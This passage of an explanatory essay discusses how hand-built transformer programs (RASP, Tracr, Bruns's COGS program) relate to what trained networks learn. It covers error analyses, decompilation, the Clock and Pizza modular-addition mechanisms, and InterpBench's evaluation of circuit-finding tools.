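A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). Once this is much smaller than Q^(−M), a network that passes is much more likely to be a good one. Taking logarithms, that happens when N is larger than about M·log Q/ε. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to L·d, so the number of examples that is enough has the order

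L·d·log Q / ε.

Doubling the layers or the width therefore doubles the bound, as does halving the permitted error. The total number of weights grows like L·d², so a bound based on that total would be much larger for a wide network. Larger programs also raise the bound, because they need a wider teacher and so fix more weights. The teacher's width includes a constant that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues don't specify, so the result describes how the required number of examples scales but doesn't give that number for any task.

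Guess-and-check starts afresh after every failure and may need on the order of Q^M attempts, too many for any network of practical size. Gradient descent starts from one random network and keeps adjusting it, so its result depends on the path it takes. With all four XOR inputs as training examples, guess-and-check can stop only at a correct network, while gradient descent on the small ReLU network usually ends at a wrong one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rely on earlier work suggesting that the two learners often generalize similarly, but they report no experiments of their own.

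The bound also applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training examples. If the training examples have at most 50 tokens, the bound guarantees nothing for inputs of 100 tokens. It therefore can't replace the length bound, which is impossible to calculate, and it doesn't directly support Zhou and colleagues' conjecture.

### The choice of language

A program's length depends on which operations the language provides. Parity has very different programs in the four languages discussed so far:

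| language | parity in a single pass, without written steps |
|---|---|
| RASP | two steps: count the ones, then apply an "is it odd?" function |
| RASP-L | no short program known |
| C-RASP | provably no program |
| ALTA | 7 rules and many layers, or 31 rules and one layer for up to 20 bits |

Anyone could also add a parity operation to RASP-L and solve parity in one line. So a short program is informative only if the language's basic operations are easy to learn, and program length can't show whether they are. Zhou and colleagues built RASP-L by leaving out operations they expected to be hard for transformers, and they admit that some of the restrictions may seem contrived. RASP-L's success on tasks already known to be easy or hard is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. C-RASP has done better on a stricter test, since Yang and Chiang designed it to describe what transformers can express,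 and a task either has a C-RASP program or doesn't.

For small transformers trained from scratch on formal tasks, whether a C-RASP program exists for the task is currently a good predictor of length generalization. Program length is at most a rough guide for comparing two formats of the same task, such as reversed and ordinary addition. Even then, counting sequential steps may work better than counting lines or rules.

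We can't yet learn much about COGS from either measure. Bruns wrote the program in ordinary RASP, which allows position arithmetic and arbitrary element-wise functions that RASP-L and C-RASP restrict, so we can't predict from its existence that training will succeed. Someone could try to rewrite it in one of those two languages, which would be most relevant to the two recursion splits, where the test sentences are longer. On the subject split, the training data already fail to meet the intent of the conjecture's third condition, because they fit a wrong rule just as well as the correct one.

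## Does a trained network work the way the program does?

Different algorithms can compute the same function, as the two XOR networks did. So even if a trained transformer scored as well on COGS as Bruns's program, the score wouldn't show that the network matches flat patterns and skips nouns after prepositions. Showing that would take other evidence, such as the mistakes the network makes, its internal activity, or what happens when someone changes that activity.

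### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours where 0 comes after 58. Nanda and colleagues had already found a trained network that does modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call Clock. Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks often use the circle differently, in a method they call Pizza.

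The difference is easier to see with 12 hours. The number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees. To add 10 and 3, Clock adds 300° and 90°. The result, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. Pizza instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs that add up to 1, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre:

| pair | direction of midpoint | distance from centre | direction doubled |
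|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° |
| 2 and 11 | 15° | 0.71 | 30° |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 390° = 30° |

Every other answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

Clock has to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes possible. Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network scored 32.8% with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

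Both methods give each possible answer c a score. With w as the angle from one number to the next, the scores are

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score gets smaller as a and b move apart on the circle. We can therefore tell from a network's scores which method it uses, even when every answer is right. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula only about 75%.

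Small design choices determined which method a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depend on the input. Networks with nearly normal attention learned Clock, and those with nearly constant attention learned Pizza. Wider networks needed attention that depended more on the input to learn Clock. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out those networks' methods.

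Whether Clock and Pizza are different depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm. In one Pizza network, for example, a group of units responds to roughly every fourth number, which narrows the answer to a set of candidates. Combining groups with different spacings leaves only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Two networks can therefore produce the same candidate sets while handling angles differently. Anyone who claims that a network "works like the program" has to specify which of the program's intermediate values the network is supposed to compute.

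### Predicting a network's mistakes

Bruns studied the errors of trained COGS networks to try to learn how the networks work. Bruns reasoned that a flat network without the program's masking rule, which skips nouns after prepositions, would treat the noun nearest the verb as the verb's agent. In "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", it would label the valve as the painter.

Bruns trained ten two-layer networks on ReCOGS_pos and examined their errors on the subject split. He included only sentences with one verb whose agent comes before it, and only answers with exactly one wrong part.

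| | number |
|---|---|
| answers with exactly one wrong part | 767 |
| of these, the wrong part was the agent | 765 |
| of these, the network named the noun nearest the verb | 740 |

The prediction was right for 96.7% of the agent errors. It was right for every error in seven of the ten networks, about 97% in each of two others, and 76% in the last.

Most of these sentences only weakly test whether the network picks the nearest noun, because they have only one noun besides the subject before the verb, as with "valve" and "baby". Sentences with two nested phrases are more informative. In "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", either the stool or the table could replace the girl, and the network chose the table. Bruns found 22 errors of this kind, and the network chose the noun nearer the verb in all of them. If both nouns were equally likely and the errors were independent, the chance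 of this would be about one in four million. Errors from the same network aren't independent, but the preference for the nearer noun is still clear.

Bruns then predicted that a new kind of sentence would be hard. The training data contain sentences like "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container". Bruns moved the prepositional phrase in 328 of them to get sentences like "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk". A network that treats "the monkey in the container" as a single noun phrase should have no trouble with these. Ten networks averaged 13%, lower than the 19.7% on the subject split. The standard deviation was 15.6 points, so some networks did much better than others. SLOG, the extension of COGS, already contained a split of this type and also reported that it was difficult.

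The program uses one masking rule for every position in the sentence, so Bruns also predicted that training on the 328 new sentences might teach the networks a general rule and help them with subjects too. But they scored 22% on the subject split, which isn't significantly better than before. This experiment gives no sign that the networks have a general rule, though they could perhaps learn one from more examples, since 328 is few in a training set of over 24,000.

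Bruns's prediction also does not match the program printed in the paper. The program numbers the nouns from left to right and takes the first as the agent. Without the masking rule, it would still name the baby as the agent but would make the valve the theme instead of the cake. The networks hardly ever made that mistake alone, since only 2 of the 767 errors were outside the agent part. The prediction fits a different flat method, which starts from the verb and looks left for a noun.

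Without its rule, the program would also fail on the training sentence "Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma", by making the tree the recipient. Trained networks presumably get such sentences right, because they do well on ordinary test data. They seem to have learned to ignore prepositional phrases only in familiar positions, which neither version of the program does.

### Do these networks use trees?

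Bruns suggests that perhaps the networks don't represent sentences as trees. A network that merged "the baby beside a valve" into one unit before looking for the agent wouldn't confuse the baby with the valve, so the errors are good evidence that the networks don't reliably do this for subjects. They are much weaker evidence that the networks build no trees at all.

One reason is that the analysis covers only a small part of the failures. Ten networks gave 10,000 answers on the subject split. If they did about as well as Bruns's other runs, roughly 8,000 of those answers were wrong, and the 767 errors analysed are about a tenth of them. Some of the rest come from sentences that don't fit the test, such as those with several verbs. But Bruns acknowledges that answers with multiple errors are common and that the analysis doesn't explain them. In some of these, the nearest noun replaces the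 agent and there is another error as well, such as an extra theme. Choosing only answers with one error gives more weight to networks that tend to make single errors, so the 96.7% may not apply to failures in general.

The network at 76% is a reason not to treat all ten alike. It had the same architecture as the others and was trained on the same examples in a different order, but about a quarter of its agent errors didn't match the prediction. It may have learned a different method or a mixture of methods, as some of the modular-addition networks seem to have done.

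The simplest other possible explanation for this mistake is a shortcut in the training data. Subjects there never have prepositional phrases, so when the agent of a simple sentence comes before the verb, it is always the noun just before the verb. Both "take the noun just before the verb" and "take the first noun" fit these examples, but only the second would be right on the subject split. The errors suggest that the networks learned something closer to the first rule. A network could use such a shortcut to fill in agents and still build trees for other purposes.

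A system can also have trees but fail to use them when it produces its output, much as Yao and Koller found with BART. Or its tree-building rules may cover only the positions seen in training, which might explain the AM parser's modest score on SLOG's subject sentences.

People make similar mistakes. Early in the twentieth century, the linguist Otto Jespersen described how speakers often make a verb agree with the nearest noun, as in "the colour of the flowers are lovely". Bruns borrows the term "attraction error" from this literature. Psycholinguists have found evidence that attraction in human speech depends on distance in the sentence's syntactic tree, not just on the number of words in between, so an attraction error doesn't by itself show that the speaker isn't using one.

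Bruns looked only at the networks' outputs and left open whether much deeper networks learn trees. Evidence from inside the networks would be more direct. Murty and colleagues, whom Bruns cites, measured how tree-like a transformer's internal representations are and argued that this predicts how well it generalizes.

### Turning trained weights back into a program

Tracr turns a program into weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start with an ordinary trained transformer and look for a short program inside it.

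Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a program. Because each part of a transformer adds to a position's vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions that took different paths through the heads and layers. The program has a separate variable for each path, and most of these variables hold readable values, such as how much attention each letter received. The rewriting would be exact if layer normalisation always rescaled by the same factor. In practice the factor varies, so they replace layer normalisation with a fixed factor and check that the network still gives the same answers.

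The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, a network with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines if it has one layer and 16,201,616 lines if it has four layers.

They then simplify the program by keeping only the variables that the network's answers depend on and replacing the rest with constants. They choose which variables to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty for every connection kept. Where possible, they also replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations, such as "key equals query". The programs for both networks that find the most frequent letter reduce to the same three lines, which average over all the letters, use the resulting frequencies as scores, and output the letter with the highest score.

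The researchers count a program as successful if it gives the same complete answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150. They trained the networks on lengths up to 50 and kept the one that generalized best for each task:

| | generalized to longer inputs | program found | did not generalize | program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

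The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition, and copying strings of only two symbols.

One success was copying a string without repeated letters. For the string "cad", the program first records the previous token at each position:

| token | start | c | a | d | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous token | – | start | c | a | d |

If the latest output is *c*, a second head looks for the position whose previous token is *c* and copies the letter there, which is *a*. This mechanism is called an induction head. Zhou and colleagues' hand-written program uses the same method, so for this task it correctly describes what a trained network does.

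Another program recognises brackets nested at most four deep. It averages over all tokens so far to get the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens. There is only one start token, so its proportion corresponds to a count of one and can be used to compare the bracket counts. The next token may be an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, and a closing bracket if at least one is.

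The method also gave programs for nesting up to depths two and twelve, but not three. The depth-three network generalized perfectly, but replacing its layer normalisation changed its answers too much. The same step failed for the other four languages whose networks generalized without yielding a program. Depth three alone is unlikely to need a different kind of algorithm, so the obstacle is more likely the particular network, which may run a short program that the method can't extract.

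Huang and colleagues suspect that networks that don't generalize contain no short program to find. This fits the length conjecture but is only partly right. Six of these networks were almost perfect at the training lengths, and the method worked for three of them when the program had to match the network only at those lengths. Some networks therefore run a simple program on short inputs but stop following it on longer ones.

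During training, accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the method would find a program. At one checkpoint, a copying network got 99.4% of strings right at the training lengths and 93.7% at lengths 51 to 100, but the method found a program only for the final network.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. All ten that learned to find the most frequent letter yielded the same program. Seven networks yielded programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats, and nine did for reversing a string, with four different programs for each task. So a program that describes one network may not describe another with the same architecture trained on the same task.

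This is stronger evidence than error patterns because it comes from altering the computation inside the network. But a program that matches 90% of answers can miss a method the network uses for the other 10%. Cutting a network down also only shows that the remaining part is enough to produce the answers. Other parts might be enough too, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

Huang and colleagues designed their decompilation method for decoder-only transformers, so it can't yet help with COGS, where the baseline is an encoder-decoder. The baseline also fails the structural splits, and decompilation has mostly not worked on networks that fail to generalize.

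### Building ELIZA in more than one way

A hand-built program is more useful for studying trained networks if there is a rival program to compare it with. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) applies this idea to ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA compares each sentence with a list of templates. "It seems like you hate me" matches a template containing "you" and "me", and ELIZA copies the word between them into its reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" If the same template matches again, ELIZA uses the next reply in a list. It also stores sentences that contain "my" and returns to them when nothing else matches.

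Friedman and colleagues worked out on paper how a decoder could do all this. Their construction uses L layers to recognise a template with L symbols. They described two possible mechanisms for each of three parts of the task, then trained eight-layer transformers on artificial conversations whose words were single letters to see which mechanisms the trained networks resembled.

| part of the task | one mechanism | the alternative |
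|---|---|---|
| copying the user's words | find where the last few words occurred and copy the next one | calculate the position to copy from |
| choosing the next reply in a list | count how often the template has matched | find the latest reply from the list and take the one after it |
| tracking stored sentences | simulate a counter that goes up and down | check earlier replies to see which stored sentences it has used |

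For the last two parts, the researchers edited the network's earlier replies and observed its later behavior. Suppose a template has three replies, the network has just given the first, and the researchers change it to the second in the conversation. The next time the template matches, a network that counts matches will still give the second reply, while one that uses its own earlier replies will give the third. The trained networks mostly behaved as if they used their own earlier replies, both to choose replies and to track stored sentences.

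How the networks copied text depended on their training data. A network can find its place by matching the last few words, but this works only if those words occur once, while calculating the position works for any text. Networks trained on text with little repetition did badly on repetitive text, and they attended more to matching words than to the correct position. Networks trained on moderately repetitive text generalized best, and only they consistently attended more to the correct position, even when many words matched.

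If Friedman and colleagues had described only the counting mechanism, their construction would still have proved that a transformer can choose ELIZA's replies, but it would have been a poor guide to what trained networks do. They warn that their list of mechanisms isn't complete, so the networks might use a third one that the edits would affect in the same way. Still, comparing two candidates that make different predictions is a better test than checking only one. For COGS, a researcher could write a tree-building program that handles phrases only in familiar positions, and look for sentences where it and a flat program make different errors.

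Sun and Toneva have a way to compare two networks without identifying either one's algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its answers, and check whether a variant's internal activity resembles the network it came from more than the other one. The score is 0 if each variant is always closer to its own original, and near 1 if neither network is consistently closer, which should be the case when they share an algorithm. They tested this on their six hand-coded programs for checking a list of ten numbers, using 100 variants of each. Different programs that sort the list averaged 0.43 with each other, but 0.01 with the two that count duplicates. If somebody compiled Bruns's program into weights, the same comparison might show how close it is to a trained COGS network.

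### Sufficient mechanisms and actual ones

Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they began writing programs that imitate human thought. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that if a program solves a problem, its processes are sufficient to solve it. They needed more evidence to argue that people use those processes, so they compared the steps of their General Problem Solver with transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving the same problems. In 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. One kind of evidence for strong equivalence is that the same problems are slow or difficult for both systems.

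Bruns's program and the trained COGS networks aren't even weakly equivalent, because the program gets sentences right that the networks get wrong. Psychologists rely on evidence like Bruns's error analysis because they can seldom intervene directly in a person's thinking, but researchers can intervene directly in a neural network. They could run a COGS network on "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", overwrite the activity at "valve" with activity from a sentence that has another noun there, and see whether the network outputs a different agent. Doing the same at "baby" would show whether information about the real subject reaches the decoder at all.

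## What goes wrong when the simulator is used for another task?

Bruns published the code of both COGS programs, so anyone can run them on other sentences. The paper warns that unintended use "WILL give invalid results or halt", and that the programs halt on most inputs. An invalid result is more dangerous than no answer because it can look like a valid one, so the user may not notice that anything went wrong.

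### Unknown words and unfamiliar sentences

Both programs begin by looking up each word's type in a hand-written table. The COGS program can't translate "The dog ate the cake in a monastery" because its table has no entry for "monastery", one of the two nouns missing from the main COGS training file, and so it can't assign the word a type. The ReCOGS program can continue only because Bruns added "monastery" to its table by hand.

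A real transformer wouldn't halt here. Most language models split an unfamiliar word into pieces from their vocabulary and then score every possible next token, so the decoder loop always has something to output. A network based on Bruns's program might therefore give an answer where the simulator gives none. A user could get a similar effect by changing the program to treat every unknown word as a common noun. This would work for "monastery" but not for an unknown verb. Bruns's scores also wouldn't apply to the modified program.

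"Ate the cake", as someone might write in a diary, contains only known words but fits none of the 19 patterns, which all begin with a noun phrase before the verb. The simplified code in the paper shows what probably happens. The decoder loop first lists the nouns and verbs, which doesn't require a pattern. It then looks up the roles for the matching pattern. For a sentence without one, the tables contain zero roles and an empty token, so the answer ends with

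`* cake ( 2 ) ; eat ( 0 ) AND`

The "AND" at the end shows that something is missing.

"The cake the dog ate" is worse. English allows this order for emphasis, as in "The cake the dog ate, but the bread it left", but the COGS grammar doesn't. The program finds a match anyway:

| step | result |
|---|---|
| word types | determiner, noun, determiner, noun, verb |
| matching pattern | noun phrase, verb (as in "The captain ate") |
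| roles in this pattern | agent |
| first noun | cake |
| answer | `* cake ( 1 ) ; * dog ( 3 ) ; eat ( 4 ) AND agent ( 4 , 1 )` |

This answer uses the notation correctly but wrongly identifies the cake as the eater. Adding a pattern for such sentences could cause other mistakes, because some patterns overlap and the program uses the last match. According to a comment in the code, one pattern "must be checked after" another.

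A simple safeguard would be to reject any sentence outside the grammar. Bruns used a standard parser with the COGS grammar to sort sentences for the error analysis, and the same parser could check each sentence before translation. But the parser builds trees, so it would have to stay separate from the translation program. Otherwise the program would no longer show that COGS can be solved without trees.

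This check wouldn't help if the program were used for another purpose. The grammar covers "A boy painted the girl in a house", which is one of Bruns's own examples. COGS attaches every prepositional phrase to the noun before it, so the right answer includes `nmod . in ( 4 , 7 )`, which puts the girl in the house. A reader might instead think that the boy did the painting in the house. The program's answer is correct for the benchmark, but a tool that used the program to extract facts from stories would sometimes get such sentences wrong.

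Even the benchmark's own files contain sentences the program can't handle. The ReCOGS training data include extra sentences with "um" inserted or phrases moved to the front, and Bruns left these out when testing the program.

### A slow simulator

According to its file name, Bruns's notebook for the 3,000 ReCOGS test sentences takes multiple days to run on a dedicated machine. If that means two days, each sentence takes almost a minute. Bruns expects a transformer doing the same operations to be orders of magnitude faster.

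The simulator is too slow to use as a translation service because its interpreter reruns the whole program in ordinary software for each output token. A transformer processes all positions in parallel on hardware built for this, so the simulator's slowness doesn't indicate the network's speed or affect the feasibility proof.

### Misreading the result

Bruns also worries that readers will draw the wrong conclusions from the paper. These are the misreadings Bruns lists, with an assessment of each:

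| possible conclusion | does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| Research on other architectures is unnecessary. | No. Another architecture may learn the task better from the same data. |
| Tree-structured methods aren't worth pursuing. | No. They may still help with learning or with harder sentences. |
| COGS and ReCOGS need no further study. | No. The benchmarks test learning, and the program learned nothing. |
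| The ReCOGS baseline was a poor model. | No. Nobody knows whether the program would fit into it. |
| Training a network to predict the input sentences as well would help. | The program doesn't test this. |

The first two are the most tempting. If transformers couldn't do COGS at all, that would be a decisive reason to use something else for such tasks, and the program removes this reason. The remaining question is how well different systems learn, and answering it requires training them. The results so far favour structured systems in some cases, such as SLOG's deeply nested phrases, where the AM parser did far better than the transformers. A research group choosing between the two approaches should give this result much more weight than the existence of a hand-built program.

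The last misreading concerns Bruns's suggestion to train networks on COGS to predict the input as well as the output. The program gets word types from its table, while a network has to learn them. Bruns cites evidence that BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, represents parts of speech in its earliest layers, and experiments on other language tasks in which networks generalized better when they also learned to predict the input. This makes the idea worth testing on COGS, but Bruns warns that the effort could be wasted if the change doesn't help.

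The program shows that a flat method can score nearly 100% on COGS, so a high score on that benchmark isn't evidence that a system builds trees.

### Compiled networks as test material

Researchers reuse hand-built programs to test interpretability tools. Many of these tools search a network for a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it's hard to tell whether a tool has found it. In a network compiled with Tracr, the circuit is known because the network's author knows which component computes each step of the program.

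A feasibility proof needs only correct outputs, but a test of tools needs a network whose inner workings resemble those of trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that Tracr networks differ from trained ones in several ways. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share entries, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in the same entries. Tracr networks also tend to have only one or two attention heads per layer, so there are few irrelevant heads for a tool to exclude.

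Nearly hard attention also causes problems for tools that use gradients to estimate how much a component matters. Suppose a Tracr head selects a single position, which has a score of 100, while the start token has a score of 50. The weight on the selected position is about 1 − e⁻⁵⁰, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²². A gradient-based tool would therefore estimate that the score has almost no effect, although changing it enough would make the head read from another position.

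Lindner and colleagues' method of compressing Tracr's vectors doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues note that it leaves the network's structure unchanged, with some components still entirely zero.

### How InterpBench makes the networks more realistic

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to use the same circuit as the compiled one. They give it up to four heads per layer and assign each head of the compiled network to a random head in the same layer. The remaining heads aren't part of the circuit. Training then combines three requirements:

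1. The new network must give the right answers.
2. When the researchers run both networks on an input b but replace the activity of matching components with their activity on another input s, both networks must give the same output.
3. When they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the answer for b must not change.

An earlier method had only the first two, which aren't enough. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components. Suppose that component does so correctly, while a second one adds x and a third subtracts x. With b = 1 and s = 4, the outputs are:

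| component replaced | calculation | output | required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 1 − 1 | 5 | 5 |
| the one in the circuit | 14 + 1 − 1 | 14 | 14 |
| the one that adds x | 5 + 4 − 1 | 8 | 5 |

This network meets the first two requirements, but the supposedly irrelevant components still affect its output. Only the third requirement reveals the problem.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed all the replacement tests on validation data. To test how realistic these networks were, they ran ACDC, a tool that removes connections whose removal hardly changes the output, on three kinds of network: compiled, retrained and ordinarily trained. They then disabled everything ACDC had rejected and measured how accuracy changed as they made the tool stricter. In all 11 tasks they checked, the retrained networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled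 networks did. For one task, the weights of the retrained and ordinary networks also had very similar distributions.

This is good evidence that retraining helps, but the comparison is with ordinary networks of similar size. All the networks are tiny and perform a single task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same weights.

The correct circuit is also known with less certainty than in a compiled network. Researchers usually disable a component by replacing its activity with activity from another input, with its average, or with zero. Only components in the circuit affected the output when averages were used, but some components outside it also did when zeros were used. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into a state that no real input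 produces.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five tools. They scored each tool by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Some of the results differ from earlier ones:

| tool | how it finds the circuit | result compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| subnetwork probing | uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep | clearly worse; about equal in an earlier evaluation |
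| edge attribution patching | estimates each connection's effect from one gradient | much worse |
| the same with integrated gradients | averages gradients at several points | no significant difference |

The earlier evaluation of subnetwork probing used only a few tasks, including some with Tracr networks. On InterpBench, subnetwork probing differs greatly from ACDC, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about four times in 10,000. The result for edge attribution patching is more surprising, because its developers, Syed, Rager and Conmy, titled their 2023 paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (the second method is ACDC).

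The InterpBench ranking of tools may not hold for language models. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every test. Small gradients would put tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

A simple function shows why averaging gradients might help. Suppose a component with activity x affects the output by

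f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))),

which rises steeply from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around x = 0.5. Changing x from 1 to 0 lowers f by almost 1. The gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.0009, so a tool that uses this gradient alone would predict almost no change. Averaging the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 gives 0.998, which is nearly right.

If small gradients are a side effect of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks, edge attribution patching may do better on ordinary language models than on InterpBench. That possibility weakens their argument that tools that fail on their small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. They do accept that good results on InterpBench may not carry over to large models.

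The choice of measure can also change how tools rank. When researchers don't know the true circuit, they often score a tool by its faithfulness, meaning how well the network still performs after they disable everything outside the circuit the tool found. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such comparisons, notes that a different method of disabling components can reverse the ranking. When the circuit is known, scoring avoids this problem because researchers can check the tool's connections directly. But researchers don't know the true circuits of large language models, so they can't yet check directly whether the InterpBench ranking applies to them.

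### Adequate for which purpose?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On this view, adequacy depends on how well the model represents its target, but also on who uses it, how they use it, and under what circumstances. A climate model can be good enough to estimate global warming but not to predict rainfall in one valley.

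A successful test for one purpose doesn't automatically show that a system is adequate for another. Bruns's program is adequate for refuting the claim that COGS requires trees, even if each sentence takes a minute, but not for translating ordinary English, and making it faster wouldn't change that. Similarly, Tracr networks are adequate for proving feasibility but only partly adequate for comparing tools.

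Sun and Toneva show how to add evidence when the purpose changes. They first tried their method of comparing algorithms on their six hand-coded networks, using Gupta and colleagues' technique to make the variants. They then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. The models' task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, "Mary".

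Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Sun and Toneva's scores, which are higher when the method is less able to tell two algorithms apart, mostly agree with this. They average 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. The earlier findings are also a less certain guide to a network's algorithm than a program somebody wrote, but without them, only the results on small networks would have supported using the method on language models.

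Sometimes a new task needs labels that the original benchmark doesn't include. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what each component of a circuit does. InterpBench provides the circuit and a map from its components to the compiled network, but no descriptions to compare with the agents' explanations. The researchers therefore read each RASP program, traced every component back to the variable it computes, and wrote the missing labels.

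### What a release should state

Anyone who publishes a hand-built program should provide enough information for others to judge whether it suits their purpose. For Bruns's ReCOGS program, this would include:

| information | for this program |
|---|---|
| claim tested | Some transformer can translate COGS sentences correctly, without building trees. The size of the transformer is unknown. |
| input domain | Sentences from the COGS grammar that use its vocabulary and fit within the program's length limit. The program still gets 78 of the 1,000 sentences in the subject split wrong. |
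| parts supplied by hand | The table of word types, the 19 patterns, the masking rule, and the rules for writing the answer. |
| behaviour outside the domain | Unknown words can make the program halt. Unfamiliar sentences can produce incomplete answers, or wrong ones that look complete. |

Bruns's paper already contains most of this. It is least specific about behaviour outside the domain, since it doesn't explain which inputs cause a halt and which produce a wrong answer. A few examples like the ones above and an optional grammar check would help.

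A release can't anticipate every new use, but it can list the likely ones and what each would require:

| new use | further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| showing that the two-layer baseline is large enough | weights that fit into the baseline and give correct answers in an ordinary forward pass |
| predicting what a network will learn | repeated training runs with stated data and a stated method |
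| explaining how a trained network works | interventions on that network, and a comparison with rival programs |
| testing interpretability tools | compiled weights, labels for the components, and a comparison with trained networks |
| translating ordinary English | a much larger vocabulary and grammar, tested on real sentences that people have labelled |
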